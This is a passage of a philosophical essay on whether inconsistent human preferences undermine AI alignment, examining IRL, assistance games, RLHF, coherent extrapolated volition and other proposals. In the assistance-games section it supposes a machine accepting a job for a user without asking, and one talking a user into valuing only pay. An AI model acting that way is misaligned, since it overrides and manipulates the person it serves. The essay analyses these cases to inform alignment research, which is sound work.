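People may also accept an axiom because nobody has shown them why they might reject it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They think the absurd reversed rules made the real axioms look better, and that the on-screen display of the gambles gave no hint of why someone might break an axiom.

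One such reason is regret. In this example from their experiment, the four columns are four possible outcomes of a draw:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two gambles each offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the second, so it is better on the odds alone. But someone who picks the first may get nothing in a case where the second would have paid €30. When Loomes and colleagues offered people a version with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% of them chose the second gamble.

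Regret can also make choices circular. Suppose the three columns of the job-seeker's table are three equally likely outcomes of a die roll, and the scores are prizes. Gamble B pays more than A in two of the three outcomes, C pays more than B in a different two, and A pays more than C in the remaining pair. Each gamble pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so someone who cares only about the odds would be indifferent between them. Someone who wants above all to avoid finding out that she could have done better will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

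Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They let the 237 participants revise all their decisions about an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. The four axioms tested included transitivity but not independence. Acceptance ranged from 40% to 83%, and was highest for the rule that one should take the better odds.

The researchers called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70% of those were intentional. Intentional violations were also more common than mistakes for transitivity.

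"Intentional" is too strong a word for some of these violations. A subject counts as breaking an axiom intentionally if she declined it at the start, broke it, and then left her choices unchanged when she could revise them. She may have rejected the axiom after careful thought, but she may also have liked making her own choices, or wanted to finish. Nielsen and Rehbeck could have overstated how readily people disown their violations, since they let people revise only if they had accepted the axiom. Both teams also picked gambles that tend to produce violations, so neither experiment shows what share of their everyday inconsistencies people would disown.

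### Do people disown framing effects?

Some people stand by their inconsistent answers to framing problems, though most people would expect framing effects to be the easiest inconsistencies to disown. Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people who give conflicting answers to the disease problem wish they had been consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the evidence for this was only anecdotal. When Frisch asked such people in 1993 whether the two versions should get the same answer, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said yes, so about a third to a half saw nothing wrong with answering differently.

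In unpublished experiments, McKenzie and some of the same co-authors showed people arguments on both sides. About 20% of participants gave different answers to the two versions of the disease problem. These people rated answering differently as mildly reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), and the arguments barely changed their rating. The result covers only the 53% of participants who had passed a comprehension question, so they probably followed the arguments.

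One explanation is that wording carries information. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, when she could have said that 15% die, probably thinks the treatment is better than the usual ones. A patient who responds to this isn't inconsistent, because she learns something different from each wording. This explanation works well for single descriptions, but McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established it for the disease problem, where both options have the same kind of wording.

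They suggest that people's preferences in such cases are often incomplete. If a person's values do not rank the certain option against the gamble, her choice may change with the description. On this account, her answers are inconsistent on the descriptive reading, but neither choice is an error.

### Telling circles from noise

The revision experiments treat each circle as a subject's real preferences, although a tired subject can produce one by accident. In his 1969 experiment, Tversky tried to rule out such accidents by giving people each choice many times and treating the option they usually picked as the one they preferred. His gambles formed a series in which the chance of winning rose a little from each gamble to the next while the prize fell a little. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but when they chose between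 the two ends of the series, the difference was too big to ignore and they took the better odds.

But if a person's ranking changes from day to day, her usual choices can also form a circle. If the job-seeker ranks the jobs by pay on a third of days, by meaning on another third and by free time on the rest, she will pick B over A, C over B and A over C, each two-thirds of the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober developed a test in 2011 that allows for changes of this kind. A ranking without a circle can agree with at most two of those three choices, so for any mixture of such rankings

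$$P(B \text{ over } A) + P(C \text{ over } B) + P(A \text{ over } C) \le 2.$$

For the job-seeker whose criterion changes from day to day, the total is exactly 2. If she applied her two-out-of-three rule every day and slipped one time in ten, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture could produce. In experiments modelled on Tversky's, Regenwetter and colleagues found that almost everyone's choices stayed within such limits. Some of these people may still have had circular preferences, because if the job-seeker followed her rule but slipped four times in ten, her total would be only 1.8 and she would pass the test.

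The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors add response times, which help because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose the job-seeker picks B over A most of the time. This could mislead us if she usually leans slightly towards B but occasionally strongly favours A. In that case she would pick B slowly and A quickly. If she instead picks B both more often and more quickly, such lopsided noise cannot explain her choices.

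Using this method on repeated choices, they found that a minority of the circles they could classify reflected circular preferences. Circular preferences therefore seem to exist but to be much less common than circular choices. The timing of a choice cannot show whether the person would stand by it, so this method can only complement the revision experiments.

### From lotteries to values

People may feel they ought to remove an inconsistency because an experimenter has pointed it out. Humphrey and Kruse reply that if their subjects had only wanted to please the experimenter, both arguments should have worked equally well, but 53% of readers accepted Savage's and 36% accepted Allais's. This is only partly reassuring, because being told that they have contradicted themselves may put more pressure on people than being told that a contradiction would be fine.

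Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment doesn't show whether people would revise their values in the same way. Its prizes went no higher than \$30, so a subject who swapped one gamble for another gave up very little. Someone who abandons one of her three judgements about Parfit's populations gives up a belief about what makes lives and societies good. People who readily revise inconsistent choices between gambles might refuse to do that. A refusal to revise those choices also need not reflect a deep conflict of values, because the person may only want to avoid regret.

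The disease problem is the closest of these cases to a moral question, and people divided fairly evenly on it. Nielsen and Rehbeck decline to say that violating the axioms is in general a mistake.

### A money pump for the job-seeker

Suppose she thinks about her circular preferences for a long time and decides to keep them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish whether she is irrational, because it gives no reason why anyone's preferences should satisfy its axioms. As Kollin pointed out in an online discussion, the theorem does not have safety from money pumps as a condition, so the money pump is a separate argument.

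She has job A, and a recruiter who can arrange any of the three jobs charges her \$1 per swap. She prefers B to A enough to pay \$1, so she swaps. She prefers C to B and A to C at least as strongly, so she swaps to C and then back to A. She is now in her original job and \$3 poorer, and the recruiter can start again.

The obvious reply is that she would see what was happening and stop. However, foresight doesn't always save her. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works on someone who plans ahead. In a version for the three jobs, the recruiter makes three offers in a fixed order, and she knows all of them in advance:

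1. She can take job A for a fee of \$1, or go on.
2. She can take job C for nothing, or go on.
3. She can take job A or job B for nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take B because she prefers it to A. Going on at the second step would therefore get her B, so she would take C there, which she prefers to B. Going on at the first step would then get her C, so she pays \$1 for A, which she prefers to C even at that price. She could have had A for nothing by going on twice and then choosing it.

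She could avoid this by resolving at the start to go on twice and then take A. But at the last step she will prefer B. Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends the axioms with arguments of this kind, objects that to keep this resolution she must either act against that preference or change it. If she changes it, she no longer has the circular preferences she was defending.

This is a strong argument against circular preferences, but it does not show which of her three answers she should drop, since dropping any one would break the circle. It also does not show that the change is worth making, since recruiters like this one are rare and she may care more about her two-out-of-three rule than about a few dollars. A defender of transitivity can answer that the recruiter only exposes an existing fault, which is that her preferences can lead her to an outcome she thinks is worse than another she could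 have had. That seems right, but how much the fault matters still depends on how often she is in such situations.

The argument applies poorly to Parfit's populations, because nobody will ever offer to swap one for another for money. Someone who holds all three judgements about them has a better reason to worry, which is that the judgements cannot all be true. That reason holds only if there is a truth for the judgements to match, as Kagan's suggestion about morality as a tool showed.

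A similar pump can be used against people who choose as Allais's subjects did. Suppose someone holds the safe gamble from the second choice, which pays a million on tickets 1 to 11, but prefers the risky one and pays \$1 to swap. An official then announces whether the winning ticket is 11 or lower. If it is higher, she wins nothing and has wasted \$1. If it is 11 or lower, she has a 10 in 11 chance of winning five million. If she would rather have a certain million, she pays another \$1 to swap back. Either way, she ends up with what she would have had without trading, minus the fees.

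If she foresees this, she can skip the first swap and save her money, but then she gives up the risky gamble she preferred at the start. To get that gamble, she would have to resolve not to swap back, and Gustafsson's objection to resolutions applies to her too. She can reply that she cared all along about not throwing away a certain million, and that the second swap lets her avoid doing so. That concern is consistent, but she has to accept that she will sometimes lose something by acting on it.

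### Why incomplete preferences are harder to exploit

Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in philosophy can also end up worse off. She may swap law with a small pay rise for philosophy, and later swap philosophy for law without the rise. The user of an AI that picks afresh each time it faces a hard choice can lose out in the same way.

Unlike the job-seeker, who wanted each new job more than the one she had, the career-chooser could have refused either swap without giving up anything she preferred. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that she can protect herself as such an AI could, by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She loses nothing by following this policy, since it only affects choices between options that she does not rank.

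Gustafsson's reply rests on the principle that, in a sequence of choices, what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. The career-chooser can no longer have law with the rise, and she now has exactly the same options as someone who had started out in philosophy. That person could rationally accept the offer of law, so by this principle the career-chooser can too, despite her history.

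This principle is plausible when a person's preferences settle what she should do, but less so when they don't, because she then needs some other way to decide, and her history seems as good as any. McKenzie and colleagues report that a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences requires some attention to the past, which may help explain why people stick with what they have and take account of costs they cannot recover. Economists usually treat counting such costs as a fallacy, but it may sometimes keep someone with incomplete preferences from trading away the rise.

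Defenders of completeness could add that her policy will gradually make her behave like someone with a complete ranking, because each refusal rules out more swaps. But two people with the same values could end up behaving as if they had different rankings, depending on which offers came first, so it would be odd to say that rationality required either ranking from the start.

Completeness is also less appealing in itself than transitivity. It would require a person to have an exact price at which she was indifferent between the money and a hat, and McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why anyone should. She might value the hat at between \$10 and \$20 and have no more exact value for it.

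Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use arguments of this kind to deny that rationality requires a single coherent ranking of everything. A person or an AI system can have coherent preferences within a task without having them across a whole life or range of uses. The philosopher Adam Bales examined a related argument, that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility because others could otherwise exploit them, and concluded that it fails. These replies work best against completeness, and none of them makes it easier to defend a circle of swaps, each of which the person wants.

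### Whether language models should be consistent

Researchers who test language models often assume that moral consistency is good. For example, *SaGE* (2024) describes consistency as "often considered the hallmark of ethics" and measures whether a model responds consistently to questions with similar meanings. The measurement does not require a set of correct answers, so a model could presumably score well by giving the same bad answer every time. *SaGE* cites Marcus's 1980 paper, among other works, for the importance of consistency, although Marcus argued in that paper that consistent rules can still conflict.

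*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives a fuller defence, arguing that the main traditions in ethics all presuppose that an agent's moral commitments do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. Treating like cases alike, having a stable ranking of outcomes and having integrity all require this.

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each kind of inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They think a model should normally be consistent, but may depart from this when it has recognisable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. They also think benchmarks that reward consistency without qualification are misguided and could do harm.

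The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because a model that changes its verdict for a recognisable reason is not varying "arbitrarily", and both sides could accept such a change. They would still have to agree on which reasons count, and a benchmark would have to take account of a model's reasons as well as its answers. Stenseke and colleagues sketch a format for such a benchmark.

Their conclusion is about how language models should behave and does not settle whether it is acceptable for people to be inconsistent. Developers might want a model to respond differently to users with different values even if rationality required people to be perfectly consistent. Similarly, if a person can reasonably keep a conflict between her own principles, it might still be wrong for a model to give two users different moral advice because one phrased the question differently.

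## Which alignment proposals each reading undermines

Developers cannot wait for philosophers to agree whether the job-seeker may keep her circular preferences, because an AI system that helps her look for work has to recommend something. People who make the common argument think no recommendation could align the system with her values.

### Where the common argument equivocates

The argument usually leaves out a step. With that step put back, it goes like this:

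1. People's choices and answers break rules of consistency.
2. So what people value conflicts or contradicts itself, even on reflection.
3. An AI system can be aligned only with a consistent target.
4. So no AI system can be aligned with what people value.

Preference reversals, framing effects and circular choices are good evidence for line 1, but the conclusion depends on line 2.

Line 3 is also ambiguous. A target might be strongly consistent, meaning that it ranks every pair of options and obeys all the coherence axioms, or weakly consistent, meaning that a system could meet all its requirements together. Alignment needs weak consistency, since no system can meet requirements that are impossible to satisfy together. But someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in philosophy already provides a weakly consistent target, because an AI can still avoid steering her into any career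 that she ranks below another one open to her. She is ruled out only if alignment also needs strong consistency, and that claim requires its own defence.

The argument also needs a further premise, which depends on what lies behind the inconsistent choices:

| What lies behind the choices | What the argument must add |
|---|---|
| Errors in pursuing stable values | No reasonable assumption lets an AI tell the errors from the values |
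| Preferences constructed on the spot | Where someone has no prior preference, an AI has nothing else of hers to serve |
| Conflict between values | An aligned AI must rank every pair of options |
| Contradictory principles | People keep all the principles after reflection, and the AI has to make the choices they govern |

The premise about errors is too strong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that we cannot tell errors from values by behaviour alone, but modest assumptions rule out the idea that people want to be ill. The premise about constructed preferences leaves out that someone with no preference between two replies may still value truthfulness. The premise about conflict is false of any system that can leave options unranked and ask about them.

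The argument is strongest when principles contradict each other, because no system can satisfy them all. But the known examples concern choices about who will exist and how well they will live. These examples matter for a system that shapes health policy across generations, but hardly matter for one that books train tickets.

The argument also infers total failure from some inconsistency. The job-seeker's preferences are circular among three jobs, but she presumably prefers each of them to unemployment, so an AI that finds her any of the three has helped her by every standard she holds.

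Line 3 may seem obvious because so much alignment research assumes it in the strong sense. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. These figures probably overstate how common the assumption is across the field, because the researchers found the papers through citations to four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback. They still show that a large part of the field has built the strong requirement into its methods, but an argument against those methods is not by itself an argument against alignment.

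### What Großmann's case rests on

Großmann makes one of the most developed versions of the complaint, arguing that alignment is not well defined. His evidence is a mixture of different problems:

| What Großmann points to | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| Values vary between people and groups | Disagreement |
| Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have shifted over decades | Change |
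| AI systems may alter the values by which people later judge them | Change |
| An "intention" may be an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or a result the user would have endorsed | Ambiguity |
| Harmless work on a protein could become dangerous if a pathogen turned out to rely on a similar one | Ignorance of the facts |
| Helpfulness can pull against honesty | Value conflict |

Only the last row describes a possible inconsistency within one person, and it is a conflict, not a contradiction. Großmann's case would be almost as strong if everyone's values were consistent, so it gives little support to the claim that human values are inconsistent.

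The same is true of *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), which treats alignment as a problem of governance. LaCroix wants institutions to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, because developers, users, regulators and other affected people want different things. Making each person more consistent would not solve that problem.

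Großmann's conclusion is also more limited than the common argument's. He says that human values do not define a unique, static target. The career-chooser's values don't define one either, since they leave law and philosophy unranked, but they still rule out many careers. He also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives.

Großmann reports two replies to his view. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people hold many different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Dai and Xiao advise managing conflicting objectives without resolving them. Großmann answers that somebody still has to keep making choices about what matters.

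He also considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough, and answers that rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. This is a fair worry about reliability, but it has no particular connection with inconsistent values.

### How to judge the proposals

Alignment proposals assume different things about people's values, so the same reading can damage one proposal and leave another alone. A reading leaves a proposal *unaffected* if it is compatible with everything the proposal relies on. It makes a proposal *harder* if the proposal can still achieve its aim, but only with extra modelling, extra decisions or a narrower scope. It *undermines a proposal as stated* if the proposal relies on something that does not exist according to the reading, so that its supporters would have to change it.

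Each of these conclusions applies only to choices for which the corresponding reading is true. The same person can make a mistake when she compares two salaries, make up a preference on the spot when she scores a chatbot's greeting, and feel torn about her career.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person has a reward function and that her behaviour approximately maximises it. If her inconsistent choices are errors, IRL becomes harder because the algorithm needs a model of the errors, and someone has to supply assumptions about which choices are errors.

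The other readings undermine IRL as stated. If she forms her preferences in response to the question, there was no reward function behind her choice for the algorithm to find. If her values conflict and leave some options unranked, no single reward function represents her, although a set of them might. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning rewards is suitable only for narrow tasks and for settings where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. This boundary is sensible, since a commuter may be willing to say how many minutes a cheaper ticket is worth, and IRL can then learn that trade-off.

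If a person's principles contradict each other, no reward function can agree with everything she believes. A developer could try to make her preferences consistent before fitting a reward function to them. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the smallest change to the arrows that removes the inconsistency. It notes that the result depends on how one measures the size of a change.

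The job-seeker shows how much can depend on that. Reversing any one of her three preferences breaks the circle:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| B over A | A, C, B |
| C over B | B, A, C |
| A over C | C, B, A |

Each repair changes exactly one preference, and each ranks a different job first. The developer could choose a repair by asking which preference she holds most weakly, but the recommendation would then depend on the decision to judge by strength of feeling, and another standard could favor a different job.

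### Assistance games

In an assistance game, an AI acts on behalf of a person whose payoff function it does not know at the start. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this definition to many people with different payoffs, who may mislead the AI to get more of what they want. The extension deals with disagreement between people, but inconsistency can cause trouble even when the AI serves only one person.

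The computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the approach to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

- the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences;
- it is initially uncertain what those preferences are;
- the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

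According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell expects the machine's uncertainty and its need for human guidance to keep it safe.

Russell's approach mostly follows the error reading of inconsistency. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage explaining the approach, which acknowledges that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their "true preferences". For example, one of two chess players usually loses, but not on purpose. According to the passage, robots can learn from such behaviour only with much better models of how people think. If the error reading is right, assistance games are therefore harder but still possible.

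The chess player is a convenient example because the aim of chess is to win. The woman who eats the sweets on her desk and then regrets it has no such fixed aim, and a better model of her thinking would not by itself let the robot decide whether to count her choice or her regret as her true preference.

Unranked options can remove the uncertainty that is supposed to keep the machine safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the machine. She may pick at random, and so sometimes reverse her choice when the machine asks again.

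Suppose a machine uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and asks the career-chooser to pick between law and philosophy 400 times. She picks each career 200 times. The machine estimates that the gap between their utilities is zero, with a standard error of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.1.$$

The machine is now almost sure that law and philosophy are equally good. It also learns that she picks law with a small pay rise over plain law 95% of the time, which implies a gap in value of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. It therefore predicts that she would pick law with the rise over philosophy 95% of the time, but she would actually do so half the time. A machine that acted on this prediction might accept the law job on her behalf without asking. Having asked her more often about law and philosophy would only make it more confident in the wrong prediction.

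Developers can fix this by letting her answer that she can't compare the two careers. This change is compatible with Russell's principles, which are stated in terms of preferences, because preferences can be incomplete. It does mean giving up the single payoff function of the standard mathematical version. Value conflict therefore makes the approach harder but doesn't undermine it. Asking for guidance is also a reasonable response to a hard choice, and machines in Chang's design do this by handing such choices back to people.

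Constructed preferences do undermine the approach as stated. If the machine's questions help to produce a preference, it cannot treat the answers as evidence of a preference that already existed. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention in how those preferences form. A machine whose only objective was to satisfy preferences could even do well by encouraging the ones that are easiest to satisfy. It might talk the job-seeker into caring only about pay and then find her a well-paid job. If she had no settled preference beforehand, the machine would not have violated any earlier ranking.

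Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI by how it influences people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to stay coherent, to be free of manipulation, and to be ones the person endorses on reflection. Unlike the three principles, this approach gives developers a reason to worry about influence. But much of the original difficulty remains in deciding which influence is acceptable, because equally careful conversations can still lead to different considered preferences.

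Contradictory principles undermine assistance games because they can leave the machine with no best outcome to aim at. This happens when every available outcome is worse than another one according to the person's own principles. The machine could ask her to give up a principle, but then it would be doing more than realising her preferences.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assume that people's judgements of outputs reflect scores that one reward model can learn. If inconsistencies in those judgements are errors, the scores are harder to learn, because adding annotators does not remove a bias they share. If people construct their preferences when asked, that undermines the assumption as stated, because the reward model learns the effects of wording and format that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

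Value conflict also undermines it. An annotator who has to pick one of two replies cannot report that she is unable to compare them. A single set of scores then misrepresents her, as the Bradley–Terry example showed. When an annotator's judgements form a circle because her principles contradict each other, any scores the model learns must disagree with at least one of them.

Whether these faults matter depends on what developers claim for the method. Smart and colleagues quote Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who used it on the language model GPT-3 and said that it aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Evidence about human values in general does less to undermine such a modest claim, although unstable answers are still a problem for it.

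Developers can also use RLHF to pursue a target other than overall preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse judgements about whether an output meets a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. An annotator could be torn about which of two medical answers she prefers overall and still say reliably which one states the dose correctly. Asking the narrower question avoids much of the inconsistency, but developers have to decide which norms to ask about.

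### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) targets people's volition rather than their present choices. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

The same method is supposed to handle errors of character. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would extrapolate Fred's wish to be better, and expects that the extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan. The proposal's purpose is to correct such errors, so the error reading does not undermine it as a target, although working out anyone's volition would be extremely hard.

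Yudkowsky also expects inconsistency and has terms for it. A volition has *spread* if the extrapolation could turn out in several ways, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It has *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

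In "coherent extrapolated volition", "coherent" mainly refers to agreement between people. Extrapolated volitions cohere when many of them agree strongly, with little spread or muddle on the matter in question, and there is no strong disagreement. Yudkowsky does not want a simple majority to decide, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Inconsistency within a person therefore reduces the weight of her wishes but does not stop the procedure.

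Yudkowsky wants the AI to do less where people's wishes fail to cohere. If their future decisions are unpredictable, it should leave their options open and wait. A young AI faced with too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI would have a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but perhaps not to fill their lives with them.

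Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it handles inconsistency better than its name suggests, and much better than methods that must always produce a score. If the French student in Sartre's example would still be torn after learning more and thinking longer, the AI should leave the decision to him. Value conflict still makes the proposal harder to apply because it reduces the range of cases in which the AI may act.

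Contradictory principles do the same, and they add a difficulty because an AI that declines to rank populations still affects which of them comes about. If it manages a society's resources, for example, the population will still grow or shrink while the question is unresolved.

It is unclear how firmly Yudkowsky holds to these rules. Later in the same text, he says he now regards the rules about coherence and influence as features of a pleasant future society, not necessarily of the starting procedure. His reason is that these rules could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

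Critics object that extrapolation might have no stable result, because what a person ends up believing could depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, or even on her mood at the time. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave the city. There are two arguments for leaving and one for staying, and she always sides with whichever she hears first. Of the six possible orders, four lead her to leave and two lead her to stay.

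An AI that simulated every order of the arguments would find a split of 67% to 33%, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", and would keep both options open for her. So the objection does not refute the proposal, but the AI could end up with very little to do. Humphrey and Kruse's experiment suggests that this worry is realistic, because one short argument moved many people towards or away from the independence axiom. However, the experiment did not test the order of arguments, and people may be much steadier about whether they want to be tortured than about gambles.

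The amount of spread also depends on which arguments are listed. Adding a second argument for staying makes the split 50% to 50%. Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate argument, which arguments are fair to use, and how much spread is too much. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would have to choose a starting procedure, and that different reasonable starting procedures might settle on different final ones. It seems right that any of these would be far better than an AI with no concern for people, but defending the proposal this way gives up the idea that the procedure only finds a single answer that already exists.

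### Instructions and intentions

A system that simply follows instructions needs to know very little about what its user values. If Fred asks for box A, it hands him box A, even if he is wrong about the diamond or made up his mind while he was speaking. In that narrow sense, errors and constructed preferences don't affect the proposal.

Obedience is a modest goal for alignment. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway if he insists, and sees little moral difference between doing this and murder. But the genie is enormously powerful, and the case against obedience is weaker when the worst outcome is that someone opens an empty box.

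Conflict between a user's values makes instruction-following harder once she has given more than one instruction. Someone who values both her income and her free time might tell an AI calendar to accept every extra shift and also to keep her evenings clear. The system can follow both instructions until her employer offers an evening shift. Then it needs a rule for which instruction takes priority, or it has to ask her. If two standing instructions contradict each other in every situation, she will have to withdraw one.

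Serving a user's intentions is more ambitious. The AI should give Fred the diamond, because he wanted box A only to get it. Errors make this harder because the system has to infer what the user intended from a mistaken request. Constructed preferences make it harder still because the user may have no intention about many details. A man who asks for "a nice card for my sister" probably intends to please her but has no intention about the colour of the envelope.

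Asking him afterwards doesn't help much either. Großmann points out that if we don't fix the intention before the outcome, we can call almost any bad outcome unintended. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might have matched everyone's intentions at the time, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on results would relabel the system as misaligned. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known when it happened.

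Fixing intentions in advance is a good rule for deciding whether a system did its job, but it is less useful to a person whose wishes only take shape when she sees the result. Conflict and contradiction also make this proposal harder to carry out, for much the same reason as with instructions, since someone can intend two things that circumstances or logic prevent her from having together.

### Standards for a role

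Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems meet the normative standards appropriate to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria specific to that job, and a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. They want everyone with a stake in a role to negotiate and agree on its standards.

This proposal does not require the user to have a complete or stable ranking of options. Once people have agreed on the standard, errors in an individual user's choices do not change it. For example, a good tutor explains the mistake in a pupil's work however the pupil feels about mistakes that day.

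Constructed preferences make the proposal harder because the standard has to cover how the assistant influences them. An assistant that shows the job-seeker three jobs can shape her preference by putting pay in the first column. A standard for good assistants should specify how to present options fairly, as some standards for human advisers already do. But it cannot require the assistant to have no influence, since every way of presenting the jobs has some.

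Conflict within the role or within the user also makes the proposal harder to carry out. A good assistant should be both honest and tactful, and the role may not determine which comes first when a user shows it a bad poem. Unlike a ranking, though, the standard can still guide the assistant when the user is torn, by requiring it to explain what she would give up with each option and leave the choice to her.

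Contradictory principles rarely matter for a tutor. They matter more for a role that involves deciding how a health service should spend its money over the next century, because the standard for that role would have to give up one of the principles or, as Eckersley suggests, leave some outcomes unranked.

### A fair process

Gabriel and Keeling's proposal shifts the question from the principles an AI should follow to the process that produces them. According to Großmann, they offer it as an answer to pluralism about values. It is therefore mainly about disagreement between people, but it also has consequences for people whose own values are inconsistent.

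Conflict among a participant's own values does not undermine a proposal that justifies rules by the fairness of the process. Someone torn between privacy and safety may be unable to rank the two, but she can still judge whether the process behind a rule on police use of face recognition was fair, and accept the rule for that reason.

Errors make the proposal harder to carry out because people who misjudge what a rule would do can agree on a bad one, and even a fair process may leave them misinformed. Constructed preferences make it harder because the agenda can affect the result. Rewording a question might reverse a citizens' panel's verdict, as it reversed the majority's choice in the disease problem. That would give whoever writes the briefing papers a good deal of power over the principles.

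A fair process can also produce contradictory principles even when each participant's own principles are consistent. Suppose three people hold the three rankings of Parfit's populations that created a circle for Eckersley's uncertain system. If they vote separately on the three judgements about A, A+ and B, each judgement passes two to one, and the AI receives principles that it can't jointly satisfy. The process needs a further rule for these cases, such as requiring people to vote on whole rankings or sending the contradiction back for more discussion, and different rules could lead to different principles.

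Großmann's objection that the proposal only moves the problem is therefore partly right, but moving it may still be progress. People who will never agree about abortion sometimes agree about who should decide and how, and courts and parliaments depend on such agreement.

### Models of value richer than preferences

Another response is to give AI systems a better description of what people care about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of options records what someone prefers but not why. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which represent values together with the reasons for them and the connections between them.

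One existing example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases. In one case, they consider how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than asking only for a recommendation. Two people whose views on abortion lead them to recommend different things could easily agree on some of what to pay attention to.

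Errors in people's choices have little effect on the proposal, because it does not involve inferring their values from those choices. For example, an hour of compulsive scrolling would not be enough to show that someone values scrolling.

Constructed preferences are also a smaller problem for this proposal than for IRL, because it assumes that people form preferences out of their values. They still make the proposal harder to carry out, since an interview can influence the values a person states. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people state their values in free text during a long exchange with an AI, it is hard to separate what they would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted. The risk remains when a language model conducts a more structured interview.

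The proposal handles conflicts between values by looking for a more comprehensive value. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. This sometimes works. For example, an assistant that respects the writer of a bad poem might ask whether she wants criticism before offering any. It works less well for Sartre's student, because loyalty covers both his mother and his country but doesn't settle which of them he should disappoint. The proposal doesn't guarantee that a value that settles the conflict always exists, so conflicts make it harder to carry out but don't undermine it.

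Contradictory principles also make alignment harder, because a model cannot satisfy all of them. A model that records why someone holds each principle could still show her what she would lose by giving one up, which a ranking alone cannot do.

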